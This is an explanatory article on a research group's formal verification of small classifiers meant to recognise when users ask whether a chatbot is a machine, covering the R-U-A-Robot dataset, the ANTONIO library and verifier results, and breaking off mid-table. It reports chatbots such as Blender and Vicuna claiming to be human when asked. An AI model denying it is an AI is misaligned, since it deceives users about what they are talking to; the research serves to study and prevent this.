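# Ekaterina Komendantskaya's group on verifying chatbots that must disclose they are AI

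## The duty to disclose and the question a chatbot must recognise

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically how neural networks behave. Most of the work has been on images. Since 2022, a group around Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Marco Casadio has applied it to language, mainly to the problem of ensuring that a chatbot recognises when a person is asking whether it is a machine, however the person words the question, so that it can answer truthfully.

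Komendantskaya is a professor of computer science at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and at the University of Southampton, with a background in logic and programming languages. She leads the Lab for AI and Verification. Casadio, also at Heriot-Watt, is first author of *NLP Verification* (2024), the group's fullest account of its method. NLP, or natural language processing, is the computer handling of human language. A journal version followed in April 2025. Three of the co-authors, Tanvi Dinkar, Verena Rieser and Oliver Lemon, come from Heriot-Watt, and Luca Arnaboldi works at Birmingham. The others, Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia and Omri Isac and Guy Katz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had already worked on verification tools.

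Two British grants paid for the research. The larger, "AI Secure and Explainable by Construction" (AISEC), ran from September 2020 to May 2025 at Heriot-Watt, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. The University of Southampton's page *Professor Ekaterina Komendantskaya* lists its value as £3 million. The project aimed to turn policies, such as laws and safety standards, into properties that a computer can check, and its two areas of application were chatbots and autonomous vehicles. The smaller grant, held by Komendantskaya and Katz from April 2021 to April 2022, was titled "Neural Network Verification: in search of the missing spec".

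"Spec" is short for specification, a statement of what a program should do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification is simply that the output holds the same items in ascending order. A neural network usually has no such specification. It learns from examples, and according to the summary of the project hosted by Imperial College London, the ideal distribution of data is typically unknown when developers deploy a network. The network is then only as good as its data, and without a clear specification nobody can guarantee that it has no bugs. Komendantskaya and Katz set out to find and formalise more properties worth proving. The shortage has persisted. *Talking with Verifiers* (2026), by Elboher, Peleg and colleagues including Katz, describes current tools as limited to a narrow class of specifications, typically low-level constraints on a network's raw inputs and outputs.

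The chatbot case is a simple example of this difficulty. Everybody understands the question "Are you a robot?", but nobody can list all the ways to ask it.

### What the law requires

Casadio and colleagues observe that legislators are moving to require chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user prompts them to. They cite California's Senate Bill 1001, passed in 2018, and a 2021 commentary by Mauritz Kop on the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. They argue that compliance "in theory" requires the network that identifies such questions to be "100% accurate", and that a failure to recognise the user's intent could have legal consequences for the designer. People can phrase the question in a nearly infinite number of ways, so the group turned to formal verification, which can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

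Under the California statute, by contrast, the offence depends on intent. According to a committee paper of the California State Assembly, the statute forbids a person to use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, where the purpose is to knowingly deceive them and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) notes that the prohibition does not apply if the person using the bot discloses that it is a bot. Nothing in this wording depends on whether the user asked, so an operator would not be in breach merely because their bot misread an odd phrasing.

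The group's own shorthand for the law is incomplete. In the slides of a July 2023 talk, *One Picture Paints a Thousand Words*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues attribute to the legislature a rule making it unlawful "for a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity". Those words match a one-line summary in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* by Gros, Li and Yu (2021), which supplied the group's data. They leave out the requirement of intent, and an ellipsis on the slide removes the commercial or electoral purpose.

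Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's summary, it requires providers to design their systems so that people are explicitly informed whenever they interact directly with an AI system. Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* describes an exception for cases where the circumstances make this obvious. The Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 are not binding, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood expects in its *EU AI Act Update* that they will shape how national authorities enforce the article. The Article 50 duty is stricter in one way than the one the group describes, since it applies even if the user never asks. But it is much easier to meet, because a clear notice at the start of every conversation would seem to satisfy it, and a chatbot doesn't need to understand language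 to display one.

A California bill, AB 410, was far closer to the group's premise. It would have required a bot to disclose its nature before any interaction, to avoid misleading people about it, and, according to a California State Assembly analysis, to "answer truthfully any query" about whether it was a bot or a human. Under a rule covering any query, a bot could violate the law whenever it failed to recognise a phrasing of the question. A committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025. California's rule for companion chatbots, which CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) summarises, also doesn't depend on the user asking. It requires the operator to disclose if a reasonable person would be misled. The governor approved AB 1609 itself, a law on customer service chatbots, on 28 September 2026.

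The two texts that the group cites therefore do not support a demand for perfect recognition. In the same paper, the group makes a more modest argument that holds up better: a system should at least answer truthfully when someone asks what it is, and designers, not consumers, should be responsible for ensuring this. A person can miss a notice, forget it, or doubt it halfway through a phone call, and the notice does little good if the system then claims to be human.

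### The R-U-A-Robot dataset

To study recognition, the group needed examples of the question. David Gros, Yu Li and Zhou Yu had published a collection of 6,800 English utterances in 2021, sorted under three labels. A reply clarifying that the system is not human is clearly appropriate for the 2,720 positive examples and would be wrong or odd for the 3,400 negative ones. The remaining 680 are labelled "ambiguous if clarify" because it is unclear whether a scripted clarification would fit.

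The positive examples all come from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling sentences from interchangeable parts. A toy version with two openings ("are you a", "am I talking to a") and six nouns produces twelve phrasings. Gros and colleagues wrote the first full version by hand, then expanded it using a survey of 34 people, who contributed about 390 useful utterances. Roughly 40% of the responses did not fit the label they were supposed to illustrate, which suggests the task is hard even for people. The finished grammar has more than 150 rules and can generate over 100,000 different strings.

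Gros and colleagues included near misses such as "do you like robots?" and "are you a doctor?" among the negatives, because with only random sentences a classifier could succeed just by looking for the word "robot". They drew 680 negatives at random from existing collections of conversation and picked another 1,360 from the same collections for sharing words with positive examples.

Gros and colleagues acknowledge that many of the labels are debatable. They label "Are you a nice person?" as positive but "are you a nice robot?" as ambiguous, because the user may already know it is a robot and be asking whether it is nice. They label "Do you have feelings?" as negative because confirming a non-human identity would not fully answer it. The labelling guide distinguishes more than 35 categories of utterance.

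Gros and colleagues then trained several classifiers on the data. They measured each classifier's precision, the share of flagged utterances that really were positive, and its recall, the share of positive utterances that it flagged. When a classifier flagged an ambiguous utterance as positive, they gave it quarter credit towards precision. The best classifier used BERT, a language model with over 100 million parameters, and reached 98.5% precision, 94.6% recall and 95.5% accuracy on the test set. Its mistakes included plain questions with a typo or unusual phrasing, such as "r u an machine".

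For a second, harder test, Gros and colleagues collected 370 new utterances from 31 people, some of whom were asked for creative phrasings. BERT's accuracy fell to 89.5%, though its recall held at 93.7%. They also tried the grammar itself as a recogniser, counting an utterance as a match if the rules could produce it. The grammar covers more than 100,000 strings, and it raised no false alarms but caught only 47.6% of the positives. This is good evidence that nobody can specify the question by listing its forms.

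Casadio and colleagues made one change to the dataset. They merged the ambiguous examples into the positive class, on the principle of "better be safe than sorry", which leaves 3,400 utterances on each side. They accepted some loss of precision to get high recall, because a chatbot that fails to say it is a machine when somebody asks has misled that person, while one that says so when nobody quite asked is a nuisance. (A footnote in their paper swaps the definitions of the two measures, but they use them in the normal sense in their argument.) The merger makes the positive class less coherent. It now contains remarks like "you sound robotic", which is not a question, and a classifier has to treat them exactly like "are you a robot?".

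### How chatbots answered

Gros and colleagues also tested 100 positive phrasings on systems then in use. In January 2021 they typed the questions into Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant, and they tested Blender, a research chatbot trained on human conversation, both in its default form and with a persona stating that it was a chatbot.

| Response to 100 phrasings | Alexa | Google Assistant | Blender | Blender with chatbot persona |
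|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed being non-human | 15 | 35 | 8 | 43 |
| On topic, no confirmation | 1 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| "I don't know" or no answer | 62 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Incoherent or irrelevant | 20 | 14 | 10 | 27 |
| Claimed to be human | 2 | 0 | 70 | 28 |

Alexa responded to most of the phrasings with some form of "I don't know" or not at all. Google Assistant did better. It confirmed that it was not human in 35 cases and gave a relevant but evasive reply in another 23, which Gros and colleagues suggest may reflect design decisions rather than a failure to understand. Blender understood well enough to reply but usually claimed to be human, probably because people in its training data had denied being robots. Telling it that it was a chatbot helped only partly, since in 25 cases it confirmed this and contradicted itself in the same reply. These counts are of distinct phrasings, many of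 them rare, so they do not measure the share of real users who would have received a wrong answer.

Answering the question is easier than recognising it, because a short scripted reply is enough. In a survey with 96 usable participants, "I am a chatbot" scored 6.3 out of 7 for appropriateness and 5.8 for trustworthiness. "I am human" scored 2.9 and 2.3, and "Sorry, I don't know" scored about as low. Naming the system's maker or purpose made no clear difference to either score, although participants found the bare four-word reply a little less friendly.

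Casadio and colleagues tested whether a language model could recognise these questions itself if instructed to, using Vicuna-13b, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model. They instructed it to answer any question about its agency with one fixed sentence identifying itself as a large language model, and to reply normally to everything else. They then searched its answers for that sentence. Precision was 51.67% and recall 58.35%, which gives an F1 score (a single figure that balances the two) of 54.81%. Accepting variants such as "I am a chatbot" raised the F1 score only to about 56%. In at least five instances Vicuna answered that it was human, with no disclaimer.

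That is a very low baseline, since a program that flagged every utterance would have an F1 score of about 67% on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The experiment was also rough, because about 40% of the answers came back empty after errors in the online service and the team left them out. The scoring also depended on whether Vicuna reproduced a prescribed sentence, which is a different skill from understanding the question. Vicuna-13b is an early open model, so the result is no guide to the chatbots of late 2026. The team's own small classifiers, trained for the task, scored between 75% and 93% on the same data.

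### From a sentence to a proof

Those classifiers work in two steps. First, a language model converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space of many dimensions. The model is trained to place sentences of similar meaning near one another, so "Are you a robot?" should end up close to "Am I speaking with a person?" and far from a question about dinner. The team uses this model ready-made, without altering it. A second, much smaller network, the classifier, then uses those numbers to classify the sentence as a question about human or non-human identity, or not. For a sentence s, the whole system computes N(E(s)), where the embedding function E maps sentences to vectors and the classifier N maps vectors to labels.

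An ordinary test runs the classifier on a set of sentences and counts the errors, but it cannot rule out errors on other sentences. A verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label at every one of the infinitely many points in a region of the embedding space.

A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x and y, and computes the score ReLU(x) − 0.5 × ReLU(y), where ReLU is a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. A score above zero means "this is the question". If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second subtracts at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5. This proves that all of the infinitely many points in that region get the label "this is the question".

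In a network with many layers, such bounds grow loose and may prove nothing even where the property holds. More precise verifiers use the fact that ReLU consists of two straight pieces, one for negative and one for positive inputs. They split the problem into cases that contain only linear inequalities, which exact methods can solve. The verifier searches for a point in the region that receives the wrong label, and if it establishes that none exists, it has proved the property. However, the number of cases can double with every ReLU, so larger networks can be much harder to verify.

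Size is also why the group does not try to verify a chatbot. Casadio and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier at the time, could handle tens of millions of parameters. BERT has about 110 million and modern language models have billions, and the group doubts that verifiers will ever catch up. Randomised smoothing, another family of methods, works on larger models by adding random noise to the input many times and taking a majority vote, but it certifies a result only up to a certain probability. The group wanted certainty, so it limited its proofs to a classifier with around ten thousand parameters, which is small enough to verify and is meant to act as a filter in front of the larger system.

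The proof also leaves out the embedding model, even the smallest one the group used, which has 22 million parameters. The verifier starts from a vector and does not check how a typed sentence became that vector.

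## How ANTONIO turns sentences into regions that can be checked

A verifier checks a region of the embedding space, so someone must first decide which region represents the question "Are you a robot?". After an earlier attempt mostly failed, the group wrote ANTONIO, a Python library for constructing such regions.

### The first attempt

In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) tried to enclose all the positive examples in one or a few regions and prove that a classifier labels every point inside as positive. Their embedding model, a Sentence-BERT model, produced 384-dimensional vectors. The data looked easy to classify, because a linear classifier, which can only draw flat boundaries between classes, labelled over 97% of the sentences correctly. When it learned from the training sentences alone, it labelled about 93% of the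 test sentences correctly.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the shape a rubber band takes around pins on a board. The number of steps needed to construct it grows as N^(n/2) for N points in n dimensions. With 1,904 sentences and 384 dimensions, that is 1,904¹⁹², or roughly 10⁶³⁰, steps, which no computer could finish. An approximation that took less computation gave a shape so small that it held hardly any of the points. The group settled for hyper-rectangles, which are boxes with a lowest and a highest value in each dimension.

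A box around all the positive examples also contains some negative ones. The group tried shrinking the box until no negative training example remained inside it, splitting the positives into clusters with a box for each, and rotating the data so that the boxes fit more closely.

| Region | Training positives inside | Test positives inside | Test negatives inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 100% | 74.3% | 7.3% |
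| One box, rotated data | 100% | 54.9% | 0.8% |
| Shrunken box | 8.2% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Shrunken box, rotated data | 79.7% | 39.5% | 0% |
| 29 clustered boxes | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| 4 clustered boxes, rotated data | 100% | 36.5% | 0% |

Without rotation, removing the negatives either also removed more than nine tenths of the positives or required 29 boxes instead of four.

The group then tested 35 combinations of region, embedding model, network depth and training method. The networks were about 95–96% accurate and gave the right label to every positive sentence inside the boxes, but the verifier, ERAN, could not verify any box in 384 dimensions. Training on 100,000 random points per class, drawn from inside and outside the boxes, did not help. ERAN relies on bounds that can grow loose, so its failure does not prove that the networks misclassified any point in the boxes.

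The easy separation of the data was of limited help because a proof has to cover the whole box, not just the points where sentences lie, and no sentence comes near some of the corners. In 384 dimensions, the corner of a cube is almost 20 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is (the ratio is the square root of 384). A boundary can therefore be well clear of every sentence and still cut through many corners.

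Casadio and colleagues suggest that the failure was partly due to the size of the boxes. The largest cubes that ERAN could verify around single sentences were 0.002 wide in each dimension, while the boxes, with a volume of 6.62 × 10⁻³²⁰, were about 0.15 wide on average. The researchers also suspected that ERAN works poorly with so many dimensions, and another experiment supported this. After they reduced the embeddings from 384 dimensions to 30, ERAN verified two small boxes, containing six and three sentences, but only for networks with special training. The three sentences were "who am i chatting with?", the same question with "iwth" for "with", and the same question without its question mark.

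That is a very small success, but ANTONIO uses the same methods. It draws small boxes around variants of one sentence, works in fewer dimensions, and trains the classifier on the boxes themselves.

### Why a cube around a sentence may be empty

Researchers who verify image classifiers usually draw a cube around each image. For an input x̂ and a chosen distance ε, the epsilon-cube contains every point x with |x_j − x̂_j| ≤ ε in every dimension j. This makes sense for images because every point in the cube is also an image, with some pixels slightly lighter or darker, so a proof about the cube covers infinitely many real inputs.

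Sentences don't fill their space in this way. The embedding function maps each sentence to a point, but most points don't correspond to any sentence. The group mentions an epsilon of 0.1 for a network trained on pictures of clothing. On the robot questions, the largest epsilon ERAN could verify was 0.001, while the closest sentences in the dataset were around 0.05 apart. A verified cube may contain only the sentence at its centre, in which case the proof adds nothing to an ordinary test of that sentence.

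A larger cube contains more sentences but also much more empty space. A cube with epsilon 0.05 extends 0.05 in both directions along each of 30 dimensions, so its sides are 0.1 long and its volume is 0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰. With epsilon 0.005, the sides are 0.01 long and the volume is 10⁻⁶⁰, which is smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. These volumes depend on the scale of the embedding, so they are useful mainly for comparing regions in the same space.

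A cube also extends equally far in every direction, whereas rewording a sentence may move its embedding far in some directions and barely at all in others. The group's alternative is to draw a box around the embeddings of a sentence and its reworded variants, so that these examples determine the shape. Casadio and colleagues call this box a semantic subspace. They call an epsilon-cube a geometric subspace because its construction uses no knowledge of meaning.

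### From one sentence to one box

Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) present *ANTONIO*, a library that starts by producing variants of each sentence, called perturbations. Character-level perturbations imitate typing errors. "Are you a robot?" becomes "Are yovu a robot?" (an inserted letter), "Are you a robt?" (a deleted letter), "Are you a ronot?" (a neighbouring key), "Are you a rboot?" (a swap) or "Arre you a robot?" (a repetition). These rules apply only to words of three or more letters and don't change the first or last letter. Word-level perturbations delete, repeat or reorder words, change verbs between singular and plural or present and past, and add negation.

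Whole-sentence variants need a language model. The group first used Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to rewrite sentences in controlled ways, and later asked Vicuna to rephrase each sentence five times. In their 2023 talk, Casadio and colleagues give "Am I talking to a robot?" as an example. They leave out changes in capitalization, which do not alter the embedding, and synonyms, which rephrasing already covers. The method assumes that all these variants keep the meaning of the original, which is questionable when a variant adds "not".

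Sentence-BERT then converts every variant into 384 numbers. Principal component analysis reduces these to 30 by keeping the directions in which the data vary most. This speeds up training and verification and tightens the verifier's estimates. However, two sentences that differ only in the discarded directions end up at the same point.

If X is a table with one row per sentence and one column per dimension, the box runs in dimension j from the smallest value in column j, a_j = min_i X_ij, to the largest, b_j = max_i X_ij. A point x is inside the box if a_j ≤ x_j ≤ b_j for every j.

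Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six word-level variants. Each of the seven sentences becomes a point, and one box encloses all seven points. The table below is a toy version with two dimensions instead of 30 and invented coordinates.

| Sentence | Change | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can u tell me if you are a chatbot? | Original | 0.50 | 0.40 |
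| Can u tell if you are a chatbot? | Word deleted | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Can can u tell me if you are a chatbot? | Word repeated | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot? | Negation | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Can u tell me if you is a chatbot? | Singular verb | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Can u tell me if you are chatbot a? | Word order | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Can u tell me if you were a chatbot? | Past tense | 0.54 | 0.42 |

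The x values run from 0.45 to 0.58 and the y values from 0.36 to 0.49, and these four numbers define the box. If somebody types a new version of the question with the embedding (0.56, 0.47), the embedding falls inside the box, so any proof about the box applies to it. An epsilon-cube of 0.05 around the original would run from 0.45 to 0.55 in x and from 0.35 to 0.45 in y, so it would not contain the new embedding.

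A box in 30 dimensions is defined by 60 numbers. The group builds one box for each of the 3,400 positive sentences. Boxes built from word-level variants have an average volume of 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰, close to that of a cube with epsilon 0.05, so the group can compare the two shapes at nearly equal volume.

### Making the boxes fit

The seven toy points lie close to a diagonal line, so two corners of the box are empty. The point (0.46, 0.48), for example, is inside the box but far from any sentence. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives a tighter box, about 0.18 long along the diagonal and 0.03 across it. This reduces the area from 0.0169 to 0.0052, less than a third of the original, and leaves (0.46, 0.48) outside the box.

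In many dimensions, the group finds the right rotation by singular value decomposition, which writes the table of embeddings as X = UΣV*. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the data extend along them. Multiplying X by V makes these directions the new axes. This rotates the data rather than the box, which stays aligned with the axes because verifiers are designed for such boxes.

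ANTONIO's flow-chart oddly puts the rotation before the reduction to 30 dimensions. Principal component analysis derives its axes from the data, whichever way the data are turned, so rotating first would not change the final boxes. The rotation can help only if it follows the reduction or if the user skips the reduction. ANTONIO is modular and allows both.

Large boxes around many sentences must be shrunk to keep out sentences of the wrong class. The shrinking algorithm goes through the unwanted sentences inside a box one at a time. For each dimension, it counts how many wanted sentences would be cut off by moving the nearer wall just past the unwanted one. It then makes the move that cuts off the fewest. Suppose that "Can u tell me a joke?" lands at (0.47, 0.46) in the toy box. Moving the left wall past it would lose two of the seven wanted sentences, while lowering the top wall would lose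 only the negated one, so the algorithm lowers the top to just under 0.46.

This is fast, but Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that typos and rewordings of the unwanted sentence may remain inside the box, because the wall moves only just far enough to exclude the sentence itself. If the classifier correctly labels any of them as negative, no verifier can prove that the whole box is positive.

The other remedy is clustering. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the positive sentences into a chosen number of clusters (50 to 250 in the later experiments), and each cluster gets its own box. These smaller boxes are less likely to include negative sentences but still can, so Komendantskaya's group combines clustering with shrinking. The definition of a semantic subspace for a single sentence includes neither step and relies only on the box being small to keep negative sentences out.

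### Boxes compared with tighter shapes

Boxes are the crudest shape the group considered. A zonotope is a compromise between a box and a convex hull, and consists of all points c + λ₁g₁ + … + λ_p g_p, where c is a centre, the g's are fixed directions and each λ lies between −1 and 1. Boxes are a special case. In two dimensions, zonotopes are polygons whose opposite sides are parallel and equal, such as regular hexagons.

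| Shape | Construction cost for p points or directions in m dimensions | Fit | Verifier support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | p^(m/2) | Tightest | Too costly to construct |
| Zonotope | m × p | Between the two | CORA, but not most leading verifiers |
| Hyper-rectangle | m | Loosest | All |

The formula for the convex hull of seven points in 30 dimensions gives 7¹⁵ steps, or nearly five trillion, for each of 3,400 sentences. A zonotope with seven directions takes about 210 steps, so computing time is no reason to avoid zonotopes. Casadio and colleagues reject them for most of their work only because the most precise verifiers don't accept them as input regions.

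There seems to be a way around that obstacle. The formula for a zonotope is linear in the λ's, so one could add it to the classifier as an extra first layer that takes the λ's as inputs. The λ's range over an ordinary box, which every verifier accepts. The enlarged network would be somewhat harder to verify, but the region would fit the sentences better.

### Training on the worst points

A classifier trained only on sentences may behave erratically in the space between them, which the verifier also checks. Data augmentation, which adds the perturbed sentences to the training data, gives the classifier more points to learn from but still leaves gaps between them. Adversarial training searches the gaps within the region for points where the classifier does badly and trains it on those.

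The usual search method is projected gradient descent. It starts from a point x(0) and repeats the update

x(t+1) = proj_S [ x(t) + γ · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes in each dimension. Its sign in each dimension is +1 or −1, so each update moves the point a distance γ in every dimension, in the direction that increases the loss. If the point has left the region S, the projection proj_S moves it back to the nearest point inside.

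In the standard method, S is an epsilon-cube and γ is a single number. The group instead uses the semantic box as S, so the search covers the same region that the verifier will later check. It also gives γ a separate value for each dimension, because the boxes can be much wider in one dimension than in another. The rotated toy box measures about 0.18 by 0.03. A uniform step of 0.05 would overshoot the short side from any starting point, and the projection would put the search back on a wall each time. Steps of a tenth of each width, 0.018 and 0.003, let the search reach the inside too. Casadio and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2022 and also scaled the search to the width of the box.

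In each pass through the training data, ANTONIO runs this search, adds the loss at the worst points it finds to the ordinary loss, and trains the classifier to reduce both. The search can miss bad points, so the verifier still has to check the classifier even when the search finds none.

### Export to any verifier

Finally, ANTONIO saves the classifier in ONNX and the questions for the verifier in VNNLIB, both standard file formats. The question for one box consists of 60 bounds on the inputs and the condition for failure, which is that the score for "negative" is at least as high as the score for "positive". The files contain only numbers, so the verifier doesn't have to process language.

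The 2023 version connected to ERAN and to Marabou, a verifier that uses exact methods. Since both formats are standard in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, other teams can run the same problems. In 2024 the group contributed what it describes as the first language benchmark to the competition. The repository, *safeNLP*, contains networks and queries for the robot questions and for a second dataset, where the classifier must recognise requests for medical advice.

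### Earlier methods for language classifiers

Most earlier work on verifying language classifiers dealt with changes to individual words. In 2019, Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues studied what happens when someone replaces words with permitted substitutes. They used GloVe, a fixed table with one vector for each word. For each word, they computed bounds that enclosed the vectors of its substitutes, then carried these bounds through the network layer by layer. This fast technique is called interval bound propagation. They also trained their networks to keep the bounds tight.

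In these methods, the choice of region is part of the verification algorithm. Casadio and colleagues separate the two, so a user can change the perturbations, the shape of the region or the verifier independently. Because they embed whole sentences, they can also handle reordering and rephrasing, which word-by-word replacement cannot produce.

The older approach can cover every combination of permitted substitutes with a single proof, an advantage the group's comparison leaves out. A ten-word sentence with five permitted substitutes for each word has 6¹⁰ variants, about 60 million. Because the table of word vectors is fixed, all of these variants are certain to lie within the bounds. A semantic subspace is certain to contain the few sentences that define it, but for any other sentence, somebody has to compute the embedding and check whether it falls inside.

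## What the verifiers could prove

Casadio and colleagues judge a set of regions by two percentages. Verifiability is the share of regions for which a verifier finds a proof, and generalisability is the share of reworded test sentences whose embeddings fall inside the regions. For regions S₁, …, S_l that all stand for the positive class,

verifiability = [V(N, S₁) + … + V(N, S_l)] / l

Here V(N, S) is 1 if the verifier proves that the classifier N labels every point of S as positive, and 0 otherwise. For a set T of embedded test sentences,

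generalisability = |T ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |T|

where the bars count the members of a set.

### The trade-off on the robot questions

There is a trade-off between the two measures. Suppose a small cube lies inside a larger one around the same sentence. A proof for the larger cube also covers the smaller one, so shrinking a region can only make a proof easier. But the larger cube also contains every test sentence in the smaller one, so shrinking can lose test sentences but cannot add any.

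The group trained a baseline classifier with 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and two outputs, or about 4,200 parameters. It labelled 93.57% of the R-U-A-Robot test set correctly. To test generalisability, the researchers made 144,500 variants of the positive sentences by applying five kinds of typing error and six kinds of word change, each four times in random places.

| Regions | Average volume | ERAN proves | Marabou proves | Variants inside |
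|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shrunken box | 7.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0% | Not reported | 50.91% |
| Cubes, epsilon 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Cubes, epsilon 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.67% | Not reported | 1.95% |
| Boxes from word-level variants | 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |

The smallest cubes are the easiest to prove, but they contain 2,821 of the variants, fewer than one per cube. Anyone who looked only at verifiability would choose these cubes, so the group wants researchers to report generalisability as well. ERAN could not prove any of the cubes ten times as wide, which contain far more sentences. It proved at most 1.33% of the clustered boxes.

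(The paper's prose disagrees with its tables here, and the journal version repeats the prose. It gives "up to 99.60%" verifiability for the small cubes and "up to 48%" generalisability for the larger ones. In the tables, 99.60% belongs to a specially trained classifier for medical questions, and the only figure close to 48% is the 47.67% for the word-based boxes.)

The word-based boxes do better than cubes of epsilon 0.05 on both measures. Since the two have nearly the same volume, the improvement must come mostly from the shape. This is good evidence for the group's main idea, although Marabou still failed on almost nine boxes in ten.

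The comparison of sentence counts is less reliable because it favors these boxes over the cubes. The group built the boxes from the same six kinds of word change that produced more than half of the test variants, so some test sentences are probably identical to the ones that define the boxes. "Are you a robot?" has only one verb, so changing its tense gives the same result each time.

Casadio and colleagues find it encouraging that the boxes hold so many sentences while covering so little of the space. Together, the word-based boxes fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the box enclosing the whole dataset. But a word-based box of average volume is still about a seventh as wide as the enclosing box in a typical dimension.

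### How much the training helped

The group then compared several ways of training the classifier. The table shows how many of the word-based boxes Marabou proved for each method, and the classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test set.

| Training | Word-based boxes proved | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11.69% | 93.57% |
| Data augmentation, character variants | 13.90% | 93.20% |
| Data augmentation, word variants | 11.30% | 94.59% |
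| Adversarial, cubes of epsilon 0.05 | 41.93% | 92.24% |
| Adversarial, character-based boxes | 41.93% | 92.51% |
| Adversarial, word-based boxes | 45.12% | 92.37% |

Adversarial training on the word-based boxes almost quadrupled the number of proofs but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding the word variants to the training data gave the best accuracy but did not increase the number of proofs. This makes sense because augmentation leaves gaps between the training examples, and the verifier checks those gaps too.

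Casadio and colleagues write that augmentation lowers verifiability. That is true of their ERAN results, where the verification rate for word-based boxes fell from 1.80% to 0.24%. With Marabou, however, augmentation with character variants slightly raised the rate for every kind of semantic box on the robot questions.

For the robot questions, ordinary adversarial training on cubes, which uses no knowledge of meaning, raised the verifiability rate from 11.69% to 41.93%, about nine tenths of the total gain. Training on the word-based boxes added another three points. This difference may be partly chance, since the group reports the variation between training runs for accuracy but not for verifiability. These figures support a weaker claim than the group's conclusion that knowledge of the semantic subspaces was the key to successful training.

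The semantic method helped more on character-based boxes. Marabou verified 4.88% of them for the baseline, 21.99% after training on cubes and 30.41% after training on the character-based boxes themselves, so about a third of the gain came from the choice of region and the rest from the search for worst-case points during training. On the cubes, training on cubes did better, with 18.46% verified against 12.17% for training on word-based boxes. A classifier mostly does best on the kind of region it was trained on, which is useful if the designer knows which variations to expect.

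Training could not rescue large regions. Even after adversarial training on the clustered boxes, ERAN proved almost none of them.

The benefit for ordinary use may matter more than the proofs. In a later experiment, the group trained a classifier on boxes built from character, word and Vicuna variants. On a test set of perturbed sentences, its recall was 94.66%, compared with 71.86% for the baseline, while precision fell from 94.77% to 81.25%. That is a good trade for a chatbot that must not miss a user asking whether it is an AI, and it doesn't depend on whether a verifier can prove anything about the boxes.

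### Why medical questions were easier

The group repeated its experiments on a second dataset, which Gavin Abercrombie and Verena Rieser published in 2022. It contains 1,417 medical and 1,500 non-medical queries. The medical ones came from Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs. The classifier must recognise medical queries so that a chatbot can avoid giving harmful advice. Experts and crowd workers had graded the queries by risk, but Casadio and colleagues merged the risk levels into one class and kept only the medical queries that experts had labelled as medical.

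Komendantskaya's group left out some of the word changes because many queries have no verb to change, and adding a negation turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", which may no longer need medical advice. They used Polyjuice to rewrite whole sentences instead.

Verification rates were much higher for the medical dataset than for the robot questions, where the best figure was 45.87%. Marabou verified between 61.57% and 66.83% of the medical semantic boxes for the baseline classifier, depending on the kind of variant, and up to 83.48% after adversarial training on the Polyjuice boxes. Test accuracy was similar for the two datasets, at 94.49% for the medical baseline.

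Marabou proved 37.96% of the cubes of epsilon 0.05 for the medical baseline and 1.79% for the robot questions. A likely reason is that medical queries lie further from the negative examples. In R-U-A-Robot, the near misses and ambiguous remarks force the boundary to pass close to many sentences. The size of the regions does not explain the difference, because these cubes have the same volume in both datasets. The scale of the embeddings does not explain it either, since the boxes enclosing the two datasets differ by only about 5% per dimension.

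Semantic training also looks better on this dataset, at least with Marabou. On the Polyjuice boxes, the rate was 61.57% for the baseline, 66.22% after training on cubes and 82.24% after training on the boxes themselves. The shape of the training region seems to matter, because training on character-based boxes gave 76.58% even though they are slightly smaller than the cubes. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the Polyjuice result, although those boxes have about 200 times the volume of the cubes. ERAN gave the opposite order, with 59.76% after training on cubes and 57.36% after training on the Polyjuice boxes. Marabou's result deserves more weight because its method is more precise.

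Shape made almost no difference to generalisability here. The Polyjuice boxes contained 28.74% of the 11,209 test variants and the cubes 28.49%, a difference of 28 sentences.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Marabou is a complete verifier. Given enough time, it either proves that every point in a region gets the right label or finds a point that does not, called a counterexample. ERAN is incomplete, and returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose to decide. Incomplete methods are often faster and can handle more types of network.

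The group compared four verifiers on the classifier trained on the Polyjuice boxes for medical queries. CORA and ERAN are both incomplete, but CORA also accepts zonotopes.

| Verifier | Type | Region | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Complete | Rotated boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Complete | Rotated boxes | 82.24% |
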